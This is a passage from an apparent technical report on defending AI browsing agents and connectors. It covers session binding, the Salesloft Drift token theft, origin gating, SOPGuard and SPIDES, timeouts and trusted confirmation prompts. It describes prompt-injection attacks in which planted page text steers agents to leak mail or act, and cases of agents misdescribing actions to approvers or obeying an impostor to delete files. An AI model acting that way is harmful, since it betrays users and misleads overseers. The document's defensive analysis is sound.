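The thief has three minutes before the cookie expires, instead of the weeks he might have had without binding. That is still enough time for a program to download many messages or create a forwarding rule, which would keep working after the cookie expired. A shorter cookie lifetime would give him less time but require more refreshes. If the malware had stayed on the laptop, it could also have sent him each new cookie as it arrived.

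The agent runs on the device the session is bound to and can use its key for as long as the session lasts. Lawrence made the same point about malware before agents were common, noting that an attacker who can't take a bound token off the victim's computer can still control a hidden browser there. An attacker who can steer an agent doesn't need malware, because the user has already installed a program that operates her browser. Google itself now offers such an agent, auto browse, in Chrome. Google says it is available to eligible Workspace users in the United States, so one browser can contain both the bound session and the agent.

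Binding a session also does not protect other secrets that an agent can read, such as login credentials. In the LayerX test that Mascellino reported in June 2026, six AI browsers and extensions copied out such credentials.

### Which device holds the key

Binding ties a session to the device running the browser, which is ordinarily the user's computer. If the assistant's vendor hosts the browser, the device is a machine in the vendor's data center. Binding could then stop a thief from using cookies copied from the hosted browser, but it would not tie the session to anything the user owns. The site also couldn't use DBSC to distinguish a hosted browser from one on the user's computer. Ackerman and colleagues explain that DBSC sends the site no device identifier and no certificate from the chip, which makes people harder to track. A site that wants to treat hosted browsers differently needs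 some other signal.

Hosted browsers may also lack this protection for now, because Chrome's first release of it supported security chips only on Windows, and data centers often run Linux. Google is exploring keys stored in software for devices without a suitable chip. These would protect more people, but malware might be able to copy them, which is why Helme rejected them for Report URI's library.

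Binding also conflicts with importing cookies from the user's ordinary browser. The key can't leave the chip, so an imported session should stop working within minutes on any site that enforces DBSC. Users may find this annoying, but a separate login for the assistant is safer because they can end that session without ending their own.

For connectors, the device is whichever server holds the vendor's private key. The vendor may store tokens for millions of users, and a break-in at the vendor can expose many of those tokens at once, even if every user's own computer is secure.

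### The Salesloft Drift theft

In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens for Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent for company websites, and used them from their own machines. The tokens gave Drift access to its customers' accounts at other services, most often Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

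Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) investigated the theft for Google and reported their findings in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*. Between August 8 and 18, the attackers exported large amounts of data from Salesforce, including support cases and records of accounts, users and sales opportunities. They then searched the data for more credentials, such as passwords and Amazon cloud access keys. On August 9, they also used tokens from Drift's email connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on August 20.

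According to The Record, the security firm Mandiant found that the attackers had access to a Salesloft account at the code host GitHub from March to June, later reached Drift's environment in Amazon's cloud, and took the tokens there. They didn't need to manipulate the chat agent. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) points out that customers probably thought of Drift as another approved Salesforce app. By connecting it, they made the security of their Salesforce data depend on Salesloft's cloud.

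Okta, a login company that was a Drift customer, suggests that binding could have stopped the theft. Its *The Salesloft incident* (2025) describes DPoP as a control that prevents the replay of stolen tokens, which was the central problem here. Okta sells products that support DPoP, but its claim is correct for an attacker who obtains only the tokens.

These attackers had reached the environment where Drift kept its tokens. If Salesloft had stored the private keys there as ordinary files, the attackers could have copied those too, which is the weakness that Lawrence found in Chrome's version of Token Binding. If the keys had been in separate signing hardware, the attackers could have used them only while they had access to Salesloft's systems. Every call would have needed a new signature from those systems, which would have made the theft slower and easier to notice. If Salesforce and the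 other services had also required proof that the caller held the key, binding would probably have reduced the damage, but it might not have prevented the theft.

Okta used a simpler control, accepting connections to its Salesforce account only from approved network addresses, and this blocked the attackers when they tried a stolen token. Drift had published the addresses it used, so any customer whose service offered this restriction could have done the same. The method suits connectors, which run on servers with fairly fixed addresses, better than laptops that move between home and office. It does not stop an attacker who sends requests from the vendor's own servers.

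From late October 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another software supplier, and used them against its customers' Salesforce accounts. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) argues that IP address limits, mutual TLS and DPoP make such attacks harder and "buy time" for defenders. The evidence supports this claim better than the stronger claim that these measures prevent attacks.

### How binding fares against the four failures

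Binding is the strongest defense so far against credential theft. It shortens the time a cookie works from what might have been weeks to minutes, and it can make a stolen connector token useless if the vendor keeps the key somewhere safer than the token. It doesn't protect passwords, access keys or private messages that an agent copies from a page.

Binding has no effect on forged input, because the assistant's own browser or server submits the command with a valid key. It has no effect on in-place misuse either.

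Binding helps against persistence only where the attacker depends on a stolen copy of a credential. It does not remove forwarding rules, false memories, or access that a steered agent has granted to an attacker's application. In the last case, binding can even help the attacker, because the service ties the new token to the attacker's key and no one else can use it.

Assistant vendors should still bind the connector tokens they store wherever the other service allows it, and keep the keys in separate signing hardware. Websites with valuable accounts should offer DBSC now, since users don't have to do anything and older browsers keep working. Neither step justifies giving an agent access to more accounts, because an attacker who steers the agent can use a bound session just as easily as an ordinary one.

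## Limiting which sites and data the assistant can reach

A steered assistant can reach just as many accounts when its session is bound to a device. Browsers already limit which sites receive each cookie, but those limits do little to restrain an agent. Newer measures restrict the agent itself, and they have very different drawbacks.

### What cookie attributes restrict

A website sets a cookie's scope with attributes that it sends along with the value. Bingler and colleagues define most of these attributes in the revised cookie standard, which the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) approved in December 2025 (IESG, *Protocol Action*, 2025).

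| Setting | Effect |
|---|---|
| Domain | The browser sends the cookie to the named domain and all its subdomains. Without this attribute, only the host that set the cookie receives it. |
| Path | The browser sends the cookie only for addresses under one directory of the site. |
| Secure | The browser sends the cookie only over encrypted connections. |
| HttpOnly | Scripts on the page cannot read the cookie. |
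| \_\_Host- at the start of the name | The browser accepts the cookie only if it has Secure, covers every path and has no Domain attribute. |
| Partitioned | The browser sends the cookie only while the user is visiting the top-level site under which it was set. |

The Domain attribute widens a cookie's scope, so a server at one subdomain can interfere with another by setting a cookie for the whole domain. The other subdomain's server cannot distinguish that cookie from its own. The \_\_Host- prefix prevents this because the browser rejects any cookie with that prefix that has a Domain attribute.

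A cookie's Path attribute doesn't reliably isolate services that share a host. If a shop and a forum run under separate directories, Path stops the browser from sending the shop's cookie with requests to the forum. But both directories belong to the same origin, so a script on a forum page may be able to read the shop's cookie unless the shop has set HttpOnly. The forum can also set cookies for the shop's directory. Bingler and colleagues therefore advise against running services that distrust each other on different paths of one host if they keep sensitive information in cookies.

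Partitioned cookies are newer. Google's *Cookies Having Independent Partitioned State (CHIPS)* explains that the browser stores each one under two keys: the host that set it and the site in the address bar. A support chat embedded in two shops' sites therefore gets a separate cookie on each. An attacker's page might also embed the buyer's mail in a frame for her agent to read. If the mail service's session cookie were partitioned, the frame would show a login page instead.

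These settings limit where a credential goes or which scripts can read it, but they do not limit who decides which requests the browser makes. Suppose the mail service uses a \_\_Host- cookie with every protection switched on. When planted text sends the agent to the inbox, the browser attaches the cookie because it is contacting the right host over an encrypted connection. An agent that may visit every site can therefore get the browser to send any of its cookies by visiting the site that cookie belongs to.

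Using separate cookies for viewing and for making changes helps protect against forged requests, and it could also limit what an agent can do. A mail service could give an assistant's browser only the viewing cookie, but the service would have to offer a view-only login.

### A browser without the user's logins

The simplest restriction is to give the agent a browser that holds none of the user's cookies. If planted text directs the agent to the user's email, it reaches only a login page. Trail of Bits recommends this isolation, which also protects the user's ordinary browser from changes. In the firm's tests, planted text could fill a user's browsing history with sites the user had never chosen to visit. An isolated agent has no access to that history.

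OpenAI's Atlas browser used to offer a logged-out mode in which the agent did not use any existing cookies, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. ChatGPT's cloud browser and the desktop app's built-in browser now start in a similar state.

A separate profile is a weaker version of the same idea. From March 2026, Atlas gave each ChatGPT account its own cookies and history, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas Release Notes*. Someone with separate ChatGPT accounts for work and personal use could keep the work agent away from her personal mail. But the agent could still reach all her work accounts, and an attack planted on a supplier's page would probably target those.

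A logged-out agent can still leak what the user has typed into the chat. It may also learn about the user from pages that adapt to the visitor. Trail of Bits instructed an agent to search for nearby restaurants, work out the city from the results and send it to the attacker. Search engines can estimate a location from the network address, so removing cookies would not necessarily stop this attack when the browser runs on the user's own machine. If the browser runs on the vendor's servers, the search engine would see the vendor's address instead.

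The evidence for keeping the user's cookies out of the assistant's browser comes mostly from how the measure works, since a browser can't send a cookie it doesn't have. This is true however well the model resists prompt injection. But the assistant then can't do anything in the user's accounts.

### Signing in for one task

The user can restore some of that usefulness by signing in to particular sites in the agent's browser. If the buyer wants to reorder a part, she signs in only to the shop. A planted note could then make the agent order the wrong thing, but not read her mail. However, she has to log in more often.

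The protection weakens if logins accumulate, as they can in ChatGPT's cloud browser. After a few months of errands, the buyer's separate browser might be signed in to her mail, the shop and the code host, just like her ordinary one. Logging in per task therefore requires removing each login when its task ends. A user can do this by hand, but few will remember, so the vendor's software should do it by default and let her stay signed in to sites she chooses.

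### Narrower connector permissions

For connectors, the equivalent limit is the scope of the grant. If the buyer grants her assistant read-only access to her mail, it can summarize messages but cannot send one or create a forwarding rule. The mail service enforces this limit, so it holds even if an attacker fully controls the model.

Read-only access can still do serious damage. A mailbox may contain passwords, contracts and login codes, and a read-only scope often covers all of it. If the same assistant also has a browser, an attacker can plant instructions to read a message through the connector and open a web address that contains the message's contents. The two permissions together are enough for a leak, even though each looks modest by itself. Users and administrators should therefore consider all of an assistant's tools when they approve a scope.

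An assistant also cannot request a narrower scope than the connected service offers. If a service has only one scope for the whole mailbox, the assistant's vendor has to enforce any finer limit in its own software. Trail of Bits suggests giving the agent a separate tool for each service, such as one for Gmail, instead of a general web-request tool. This leaves fewer possible actions to check, but the vendor may need dozens of tools, and the agent handles unfamiliar services less well.

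### Chrome's Agent Origin Sets

With separate logins, the user has to decide in advance which accounts the agent may need. Google's design for Chrome tries to make that decision automatically. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two sets of origins for each task. The agent may read pages from the first set, and may also click and type on pages from the second. Chrome would hide an embedded advertisement from the model if the ad's origin was in neither set.

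The model that plans the task proposes new origins, and a separate gating function checks whether they are relevant. This function does not receive web page content, so planted text cannot influence it directly. Chrome runs a similar check when a page tries to move the agent to a new origin. It also restricts web addresses written by the model to known, public ones, because a made-up address can carry stolen data.

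When the buyer asks for a summary of the supplier's page, the gate should reject a request to open her mail. The late-delivery task is harder because her mail, the shop and the supplier's site could all be relevant. If the gate allows access to all three, an attacker can again plant text on the supplier's page to try to make the assistant use her mail.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner object that Google does not explain how Chrome determines relevance or how well the decision withstands malicious input. The objection is a good one because, although the gate has no access to the page, the planner that makes the proposal does. A planted note might lead the planner to conclude that it must check an order confirmation in the user's mail before it can summarize a product. Whether the gate would accept that reason depends on what the planner passes to it. Google has not published a success rate for such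 attacks.

Parker writes that Google's first version, unlike the full design, tracked only the origins on which the agent could both read and act. This may explain why Chrome with Gemini still read frames from other origins when Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested it in early 2026. Or the origin sets may have covered only the new agent and not ordinary page summaries. Google planned to adjust the gate after seeing how it affected real tasks, because a gate that is too strict interrupts legitimate work.

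### A rule based on what the chat has read

Trail of Bits proposes that the assistant's software keep a list of the origins of all pages and attachments in the chat, counting each file as a separate origin. The list determines where the agent may send requests, so nobody has to judge relevance. If the list is empty, the agent may request anything. If it contains one origin, the agent may send requests only to that origin. If it contains two or more, the agent may send none, because nobody can tell which source influenced the model.

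The rule works well on the buyer's original request:

| Step | Origins in the chat | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She asks for a summary, and the agent opens the supplier's page | None, then the supplier | Allowed |
| The planted note tells the agent to open her mail | The supplier | Blocked |
| The note tells the agent to send its findings to the attacker's site | The supplier | Blocked |
| The agent opens the supplier's data sheet on the same origin | The supplier | Allowed |

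Now suppose she asks the assistant to take the part number from the supplier's page and order that part from the online shop. The assistant opens the supplier's page and finds the number, but it cannot open the shop because the chat now contains text from another origin. She would have to start a new chat and enter the number herself. This is safe, but moving information between the sites is part of the work she wanted to delegate.

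Web search is also a problem because results contain text from many sites and an attacker can use a search to leak data. Trail of Bits would therefore treat search as a source with multiple origins and allow it only in an empty chat. Read strictly, the rule then stops the agent from opening any of the results. This version would block much of what people use a browsing agent for, though Trail of Bits calls its approach flexible if well designed. The firm presents the approach as a long-term proposal that needs more research and has not published a test of it.

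The rule also does not stop attacks within one site. Trail of Bits' malicious Instagram message could still make the agent collect other conversations and send them to the attacker through Instagram's chat, because every request would go to the same origin.

### Tracking where each piece of text came from

The assistant could order the part if its software could distinguish a harmless part number from the contents of a private message. Wang and colleagues built a defense, SOPGuard, that takes a first step toward this by tracking where each piece of text came from.

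The SOPBench benchmark measures how often agents carry private data between sites. A user first asks an agent to do something on a page with private information, such as a bank account or an inbox. The user then asks for an ordinary task on an imitation of X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit or Google Forms, where an attacker has planted a request for that information. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the requested data on the second site.

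Atlas, using GPT-5.5, leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs. The success rate varied greatly with the destination. BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser using the older GPT-5.4, leaked personnel data to the Reddit page in 3% of runs but leaked email data to Google Forms in every run. Filling in requested details is normal on a form, so the model may find the attack harder to recognize there. When the researchers had another model refine the planted text over repeated attempts, the Reddit rate rose from 3% to 49%.

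Private data sometimes leaked without an attacker. When a page contained a frame from another site and the user asked BrowserOS to write a summary into a text box, it copied the frame's private data every time. It did not do this when it visited the two sites one after the other without any planted text.

SOPGuard works as follows:

1. When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard stores the text with a label for the page's origin.
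2. When the agent produces something new, such as a summary, the model identifies which stored items it used. The new text receives their labels.
3. When the agent tries to type text into a page, SOPGuard compares the labels with that page's origin.
4. If they differ, SOPGuard stops the action and asks the user to approve or deny it.

The buyer could then order her part after one confirmation. If the agent followed a planted note and tried to paste her mail into a review on the supplier's site, she would see a warning that text from her mail service was about to be sent there.

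SOPGuard reduced violations on the benchmark to zero. It had no measurable effect on how many ordinary tasks the agent completed and increased running time by just 2 to 6%. But a warning prevents a leak only if the user denies the action, and Wang and colleagues do not report a test with real users.

The second step is also a possible weakness, because the model that reads the planted text assigns the labels. An attacker could try to cause it to label a stolen message as coming from the attacker's own page. Wang and colleagues tried such attacks, which raised the violation rate only slightly. Labeling every new text with all the sites the agent had visited would avoid the problem but cause many false alarms. The paper describes checks on tools that type text, so it is unclear whether SOPGuard would catch data that the agent puts in a web address.

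Wang and colleagues also tested five detectors that look for planted instructions, as an alternative to tracking data. None had low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms. One of the best, WebSentinel, missed at most 1% of the malicious pages but flagged 6 to 44% of clean ones, depending on the type of site.

### Labels within a page

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that the origin is the wrong boundary for agents, citing two cases. In the first, an agent had to check a speaker's discount on one site against its regular price on another. SOPGuard prompted for approval in all 25 runs, although no private data was involved. In the second, a malicious direct message told the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into her public profile on the same social network. Because everything happened within one origin, SOPGuard never prompted for approval, and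 the attack succeeded in all 25 runs.

SPIDES instead uses labels for individual parts of a page. The user keeps a list of sites whose operators she trusts. Those operators mark which parts of their pages come from strangers, such as reviews, and which parts are private. They also specify which sites may receive the private parts. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as public and untrusted.

SPIDES replaces each piece of untrusted or private text with a placeholder, so the agent does not see the text at first. To summarize the reviews on the supplier's page, the agent can pass the placeholders to a second model that has no tools. That model may be fooled by the planted note, but it can only write a bad summary.

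Sometimes the agent needs to see the text itself, for example to choose a product based on its reviews. It can ask for this, but SPIDES then treats all the agent's later decisions as possibly influenced by an attacker. From then on, the agent needs the user's approval to click a button or submit a form on a trusted site. It can type private information into a page without approval only if the site is a permitted recipient. SPIDES always blocks tools that run arbitrary code.

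To test the system, the researchers built 28 connected websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed a very strong attacker. When planted instructions reached a model with tools, the test replaced the model's response with the attacker's chosen actions. The results therefore measure the defense around the model and give little evidence of how easily the model is fooled.

No attack succeeded against SPIDES, while 53 to 73% succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. This is consistent with SOPGuard's earlier result of zero on SOPBench, because SOPBench contained only leaks between sites, while the new test also included unwanted actions and leaks within one site.

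The following table shows the share of ordinary tasks that agents completed, calculated from the paper's results for its two kinds of task.

| Model | No defense | SOPGuard | SPIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 93% | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 86% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 58% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 66% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 90% | 82% |

SPIDES lowered the scores of the GPT models and Sonnet 5 by 5 to 11 percentage points. Opus 5.5 scored higher with SPIDES, partly because SPIDES hid credentials and phishing messages that otherwise caused the provider's safety filters to block some tasks. This gain may disappear if the filters change. SPIDES also averaged 1.84 approval requests per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard, and roughly doubled the cost of running the agent.

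Hiding untrusted text is not enough. Zverev and colleagues also tested UCM, an earlier system that hides such text but lets the second model pass back short answers, such as a number. Planted commands never worked against UCM, but false data succeeded in 43 to 63% of the relevant attacks because the agent acted on the answer without treating it as untrusted. In the buyer's case, a stranger's post could give a false price that leads the agent to place an order.

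The perfect score for SPIDES assumes correct labels. The researchers labeled their own websites, but real operators would have to label every page and keep the labels up to date. The researchers compare this work to adding accessibility information, which many sites already provide. The comparison is fair in terms of effort, but it also suggests that many sites would label their pages badly or not at all. The test also assumed that the user always recognizes a bad approval request. SPIDES lets an agent that has seen no untrusted text send private data anywhere, so an agent can still leak data by mistake.

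### What vendors ship now

SOPGuard and SPIDES are research prototypes, and vendors' current limits are simpler. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser based agentic work* directs former Atlas users to the desktop app and a Chrome extension, so they can choose between separate cookies and their signed-in profile. In that profile, Codex requests permission for each new site, which is a form of per-site access.

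Google ships origin gating in Chrome, at least in the reduced form that Parker described. Anthropic blocks Claude for Chrome from some sensitive sites, including banks, according to Roesner and Kohlbrenner. A fixed list like this is easy to enforce and protects the most obvious targets, but it would not include the buyer's email, which an attacker could use to reset many of her other passwords.

The seven-browser study also found that Brave, Chrome with Gemini and Claude for Chrome read other open tabs only after the user included them. This limit adds little work for the user because she has already chosen the material for her task. It does not stop an agent that can open a new page by itself.

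### Which failures a smaller reach prevents

Limits on reach work best against in-place misuse. They can protect every account that a task does not need, even when the model follows the planted text, but they protect the needed account much less. If the buyer asks for help with her mail, a malicious message could still lead the assistant to misuse that mail. Of the measures here, only SPIDES and a read-only grant offer much protection against this.

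These limits do not keep out forged input, and some of them fail to contain it. An outsider who can enter a command as the buyer can ask for a summary of her mail, and Chrome's gate would correctly classify her mail as relevant to that task. The Trail of Bits rule would also allow the request, because a new chat contains no origins. Keeping the assistant logged out of an account or giving a connector narrow access still limits the damage, because these limits apply no matter who gave the command.

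An attacker who steals credentials gains less when the agent's browser holds fewer cookies and its tokens carry fewer rights. The HttpOnly cookie attribute also keeps page scripts from copying a session cookie. Passwords and keys that the agent can read in a mailbox or on a page remain exposed unless the software tracks where they go.

Read-only access keeps an attacker from persisting through forwarding rules or similar changes at the connected service. The origin-based defenses can fail when text passes through the assistant's memory. If the assistant saves a note from the supplier's page and recalls it in a new chat, the note may have no record of its origin, and the software would then treat it like something the buyer had said. This is another reason to record where each memory came from.

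Vendors can already start each task in a browser without logins and add only the accounts the task needs, with read-only access where that is enough. This has the strongest case of these measures because it doesn't depend on a model's judgment or on changes to other people's websites. Deciding which accounts a task needs is harder, particularly for open-ended tasks, but software that derives permissions from the user's request could help. SOPGuard's tracking is a reasonable addition for tasks that span several sites. The Trail of Bits rule is too strict for everyday use, but it would suit a scheduled task that reads a single site when nobody is available to approve its actions.

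## Session timeouts, re-authentication and user confirmation

An assistant with access only to a user's email can still misuse it after reading a malicious message. Websites have long limited what can happen in a valid session by ending it after a time, or by asking the user to re-authenticate or confirm before an important action. Timeouts are much less effective when an agent is active. Confirmation can still work if the agent can neither answer the prompt nor choose its wording.

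### Idle and absolute timeouts

An idle timeout ends a session after a period without activity, while an absolute timeout ends it a fixed time after login, regardless of activity. NIST calls these inactivity and overall timeouts, and says services should periodically check that the user has not walked away without logging out.

NIST's *Authentication Assurance Levels*, part of its July 2025 guidelines (SP 800-63B-4), gives session time limits for three levels of confidence in the user's identity.

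| Level | Absolute timeout | Idle timeout |
|---|---|---|
| AAL1, basic confidence | 30 days, recommended | Optional |
| AAL2, high confidence | 24 hours, recommended | 1 hour, recommended |
| AAL3, very high confidence | 12 hours, required | 15 minutes, recommended |

US federal agencies must use at least AAL2 when they make personal information available online. The AAL2 limits used to be stricter. An earlier edition of NIST's *Authenticator Assurance Levels* required a new login after 12 hours or 30 minutes of inactivity.

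NIST also lets services extend the time limits for sessions bound to a device. This makes sense when the threat is a stolen session, but it gives an attacker who steers an agent on the user's own device more time to act.

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on web security, recommends much shorter idle timeouts. Its common ranges are 2 to 5 minutes for high-value applications and 15 to 30 minutes for low-risk ones, according to Mason's *Limit user session time*, a customer's request to the software company Port. OWASP also says every session should have an absolute timeout. A checklist by James at the security company TrustedSec gives a range of 4 to 8 hours for this timeout.

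These limits are short because a session is as powerful as the login that started it. OWASP's *Session Management Cheat Sheet* describes a session identifier as temporarily equivalent to the strongest login method the application uses. If the buyer logs in to her bank with a password and a fingerprint, anything that can use her session afterwards can use her account without either.

### When the agent keeps the session active

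NIST defines the idle timeout by the user's activity, but under its rules any activity in the session resets the timer. When a person is using a browser, user activity and session activity are nearly the same. An agent's requests also reset the timer, so the service can no longer treat activity as a sign that a person is present.

Suppose the buyer's mail service has an idle timeout of one hour, and her assistant checks the inbox in her browser every half hour. The timeout never takes effect, even if she is on vacation. Y-Security's *Testing Session Timeout* (2022), a copy of an OWASP testing guide, describes how a human attacker can use the same weakness to keep a hijacked session open by sending occasional requests.

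Idle timeouts still protect accounts that the agent isn't using. If the buyer checks her bank balance in the morning and her assistant reads the supplier's page in the afternoon, the bank has probably logged her out by then. A note on that page could not make the assistant send a transfer through the old session.

Unlike the mail service, the assistant's software can distinguish the user's clicks from the model's. The vendor could therefore also track the user's inactivity separately and sign the agent out of sensitive sites when she has been away too long. Tasks that she scheduled for her absence would need an exception, preferably for one account at a time.

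A session can also expire without the user having to log in again. Many sites let people log in through another company, such as Google or their employer's login provider. NIST warns that the provider's session may outlast the site's, in which case the site can obtain a new login without the user doing anything. An agent facing an expired session might only have to click "sign in". A browser that fills in saved passwords can have a similar effect. A site that requires the user herself to log in again must therefore ask the provider for a fresh login and check that one took place.

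### What a shorter session achieves

A model with invented numbers helps to separate the cases in which shorter sessions reduce risk from those in which they don't. Assume that the buyer's assistant, while signed in to her mail, reads 0.02 hostile items per hour, or one every 50 hours. Assume also that each item has a 5% chance of making the assistant misuse her mail. Successful attacks then happen at an average rate of 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001 per signed-in hour. If they happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of at least one success in T signed-in hours is

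1 − exp(−0.001T)

where exp(−0.001T) is the chance of no success at all.

| Use over 30 days | Signed-in hours | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| One session that lasts the whole time | 720 | 51% |
| Thirty 24-hour sessions, one straight after another | 720 | 51% |
| One hour a day | 30 | 3% |

Each 24-hour session carries a 2.4% risk, but thirty of them carry the same total risk as one 30-day session, so logging in again every morning does not help if the assistant is signed in all day.

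The last row depends on what the assistant does while it is signed out. At the assumed rate, it reads about 14 hostile items in a month. If it reads most of them while signed out, the risk to her mail falls to 3%. But if it does all its reading during the one signed-in hour each day, it reads all 14 while it has access to her mail, and the risk goes back up to 51%. The useful measure is therefore how much untrusted text the assistant reads while it has access. Signing it out at the end of each task reduces that amount more reliably than a timer does.

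Making the model more resistant has a similar effect in this calculation. If each item succeeded 0.5% of the time instead of 5%, the risk over 720 hours would fall from 51% to 7%, the same as for 72 hours at the original rate. Real attacks are less regular than assumed here, so the percentages only illustrate the pattern.

A timeout can also cut off an attack already under way. An assistant may need hours to copy a large mailbox message by message, so an absolute timeout could stop it partway. But an assistant can create a forwarding rule in seconds, and no practical timeout is short enough to prevent that.

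Absolute timeouts are more useful against stolen cookies. A cookie stolen at a random moment in a 30-day session works for another 15 days on average, compared with 12 hours in a 24-hour session. Thirty 24-hour sessions are much safer against this attack than one 30-day session, because a stolen cookie stops working when its session ends.

### Re-authentication before a sensitive action

A service can also ask for proof of identity again when the user tries to do something important, which is called step-up authentication. A bank might let a customer view her balance with an ordinary session but ask for her fingerprint before a transfer.

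For connectors, RFC 9470, an OAuth standard from 2023, lets a service demand this:

1. The assistant's software sends a request with its access token.
2. The service refuses, and its reply specifies a stronger login method, a maximum age for the login, or both.
3. The software sends the user to the login server with those requirements.
4. The user authenticates, and the server issues a new token that records how and when she did so.
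5. The software repeats the request with the new token.

The new token records that the buyer logged in but not why. If she re-authenticates to pay a supplier, a steered assistant could use the same token for a different payment until the token expires or the login becomes too old. This form of step-up authentication shows that she was recently present, which an idle timeout doesn't, but it doesn't show that she wanted the other payment.

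Passkeys make re-authentication hard to fake. A passkey is a key pair whose private half stays under the control of the user's device or password manager. Before the device signs the service's challenge, the service can require user verification, such as a PIN or a fingerprint, and planted text can't supply a fingerprint. But the device doesn't display what the challenge stands for, as Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) point out in *Approve What, Exactly?*. The user sees only what the page or app shows her.

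European payment rules require the approval code for a transfer to depend on the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code. If the buyer approves $200 to her supplier, an attacker cannot use that approval to send $2,000 to somebody else. Two existing login standards, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication and Rich Authorization Requests, could together do something similar for connectors by sending the details of a particular action to the user's phone.

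An approver can judge most payments from the amount and payee, but other actions have more parts. An injected email, for example, may have its harmful part in the body or in an extra recipient. When Kodathala and colleagues simulated an approver who saw only the amount and payee, 20% of attacks got through, compared with 6% when the approver saw the full action.

The checks so far differ in two respects that matter for a steered agent.

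| Check | Can the agent pass it without the user? | What the user approves |
|---|---|---|
| New login after a timeout | Sometimes, through a saved password or another live login | Access to the whole account |
| Step-up with a passkey | No, if the device demands a fingerprint or PIN | A recent login |
| Question in the assistant's chat | Possibly | The assistant's description |
| Payment approval under the European rules | No, if the approval happens outside the agent's reach | The amount and payee |

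### Who answers the prompt

An approval gives little protection if the agent, or the person steering it, can supply that approval. Kodathala and colleagues cite a two-week red-team study in which an outsider changed his display name on the chat service Discord to the owner's and opened a private channel with an agent. The agent took him for the owner, deleted its memory and configuration files and gave him administrative access. In another case, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both answers came from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the owner.

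A browsing agent might press a consent button itself, as in the earlier tests of application approvals, so the prompt must appear somewhere the agent can't click or type, such as the browser's own interface or the user's phone. The user should also register her passkey before the agent starts work, because otherwise an attacker who controls the agent may be able to register his own and approve his own requests.

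A separate phone may not be necessary for confirmation. *Approve What, Exactly?* found that a trusted confirmation window on the agent's own computer stopped as many attacks as a phone did, apart from differences caused by an extra option on the phone. This is partly because its tests never let the attacker control the computer's display. Planted text normally gives an attacker control of the agent but not the operating system, so the result fits the buyer's situation well. The phone would be safer against malware.

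### What the user sees

In many products, the model writes the description that the user reads before approving an action. An attacker who steers the model can make it describe a harmless action and carry out a different one. Researchers at the security company Checkmarx named this attack Lies-in-the-Loop in 2025. The vendors they notified did not consider it a threat their products were meant to resist.

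Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, published in June, gives a name, consent integrity, to the property that such approvals lack. A system has it if it meets four conditions:

- Trusted software, and not the agent, describes the action to the user, based on the action itself.
- The description includes everything relevant to security, such as where data will go.
- The agent can neither alter the prompt nor answer it.
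- The system then runs only the action that the user approved.

Weng built a prototype for coding agents, which act by running commands. The prototype examines each command, undoes attempts to disguise it and looks for dangerous effects. If it can't work out what a command does, it marks the command as uninspectable and asks the user. The prototype covers the description of the command and the link between approval and execution. Weng assumed the rest, including a prompt that the agent cannot tamper with.

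The prototype flagged 90.0% of 1,330 commands from a public catalog of ways to abuse ordinary programs. The 10.0% it let through without a prompt all used programs on its list of trusted tools. In a second test, on 28,798 examples of normal commands, it prompted the user about 95.9% of them and marked 87.0% uninspectable, mostly because the program was not on the trusted list. A longer list would reduce the prompts but let more abuse through. No programmer would read a prompt for nearly every command, so the prototype is far from usable as it stands.

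A web form is usually easier to interpret than a command, since it has fields for the recipient and the amount. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifiable Action Card*, published in September, apply the same idea to a browsing agent. Their system works as follows:

1. It marks text from web pages as untrusted before the model reads it.
2. Before the agent submits a form, the browser's software reads the destination, recipient, amount and any attached file from the form itself, including hidden fields.
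3. The software compares these with the user's typed request. It rates the action as high risk if she never mentioned the recipient or the amount, or if she only asked for information.
4. The browser shows the details on a card in its own interface, where the page cannot change them. The most prominent button is Deny.
5. When the form is sent, the software checks the recipient and amount again and cancels the action if either has changed.

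In one test, a button labeled as saving a draft sent a bank transfer to an attacker. An ordinary confirmation repeated the button's label, and the simulated user approved it. The confirmation card instead showed the transfer, the amount and the attacker's address.

Irshad and colleagues tested 13 attacks and 11 legitimate tasks on five models, in 293 trials. Attacks succeeded 78% of the time without any confirmation, 72% with an ordinary confirmation and 0% with the card. Agents completed 78% of legitimate tasks with the card and 80% without it. Leaving out the untrusted-text marks made no difference to security, which suggests that the check on the action provides most of the protection. The models were older ones, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their age matters less than usual because the check happens after the model has decided what to do.

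If the trials were divided evenly, only about 40 of them tested attacks against the card, so the true success rate could be several percent rather than zero. More importantly, the users were simulated, and with the card they refused every action that the software rated as high risk. The experiment therefore shows that the software flagged all the attacks without blocking legitimate tasks, but not that real people would heed the warning. Irshad and colleagues attribute the whole gap between the two kinds of confirmation to the card's accurate description, but some of it may come from the risk rating, which the ordinary confirmation lacked.

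Kodathala and colleagues separated these effects better, again with simulated approvers. They replayed 609 pairs of ordinary tasks and injected attacks in which the agent lied about what it was doing. An approver who compared the prompt with the task let 54% of attacks through when the agent wrote the prompt, and 3% when trusted software did. But if the software's prompt also included the agent's explanation and the approver believed it, the rate stayed at 54%. Removing the explanation lowered it to 5%. An assistant should therefore leave its own account of an action off the approval screen, or at least hide it by default.

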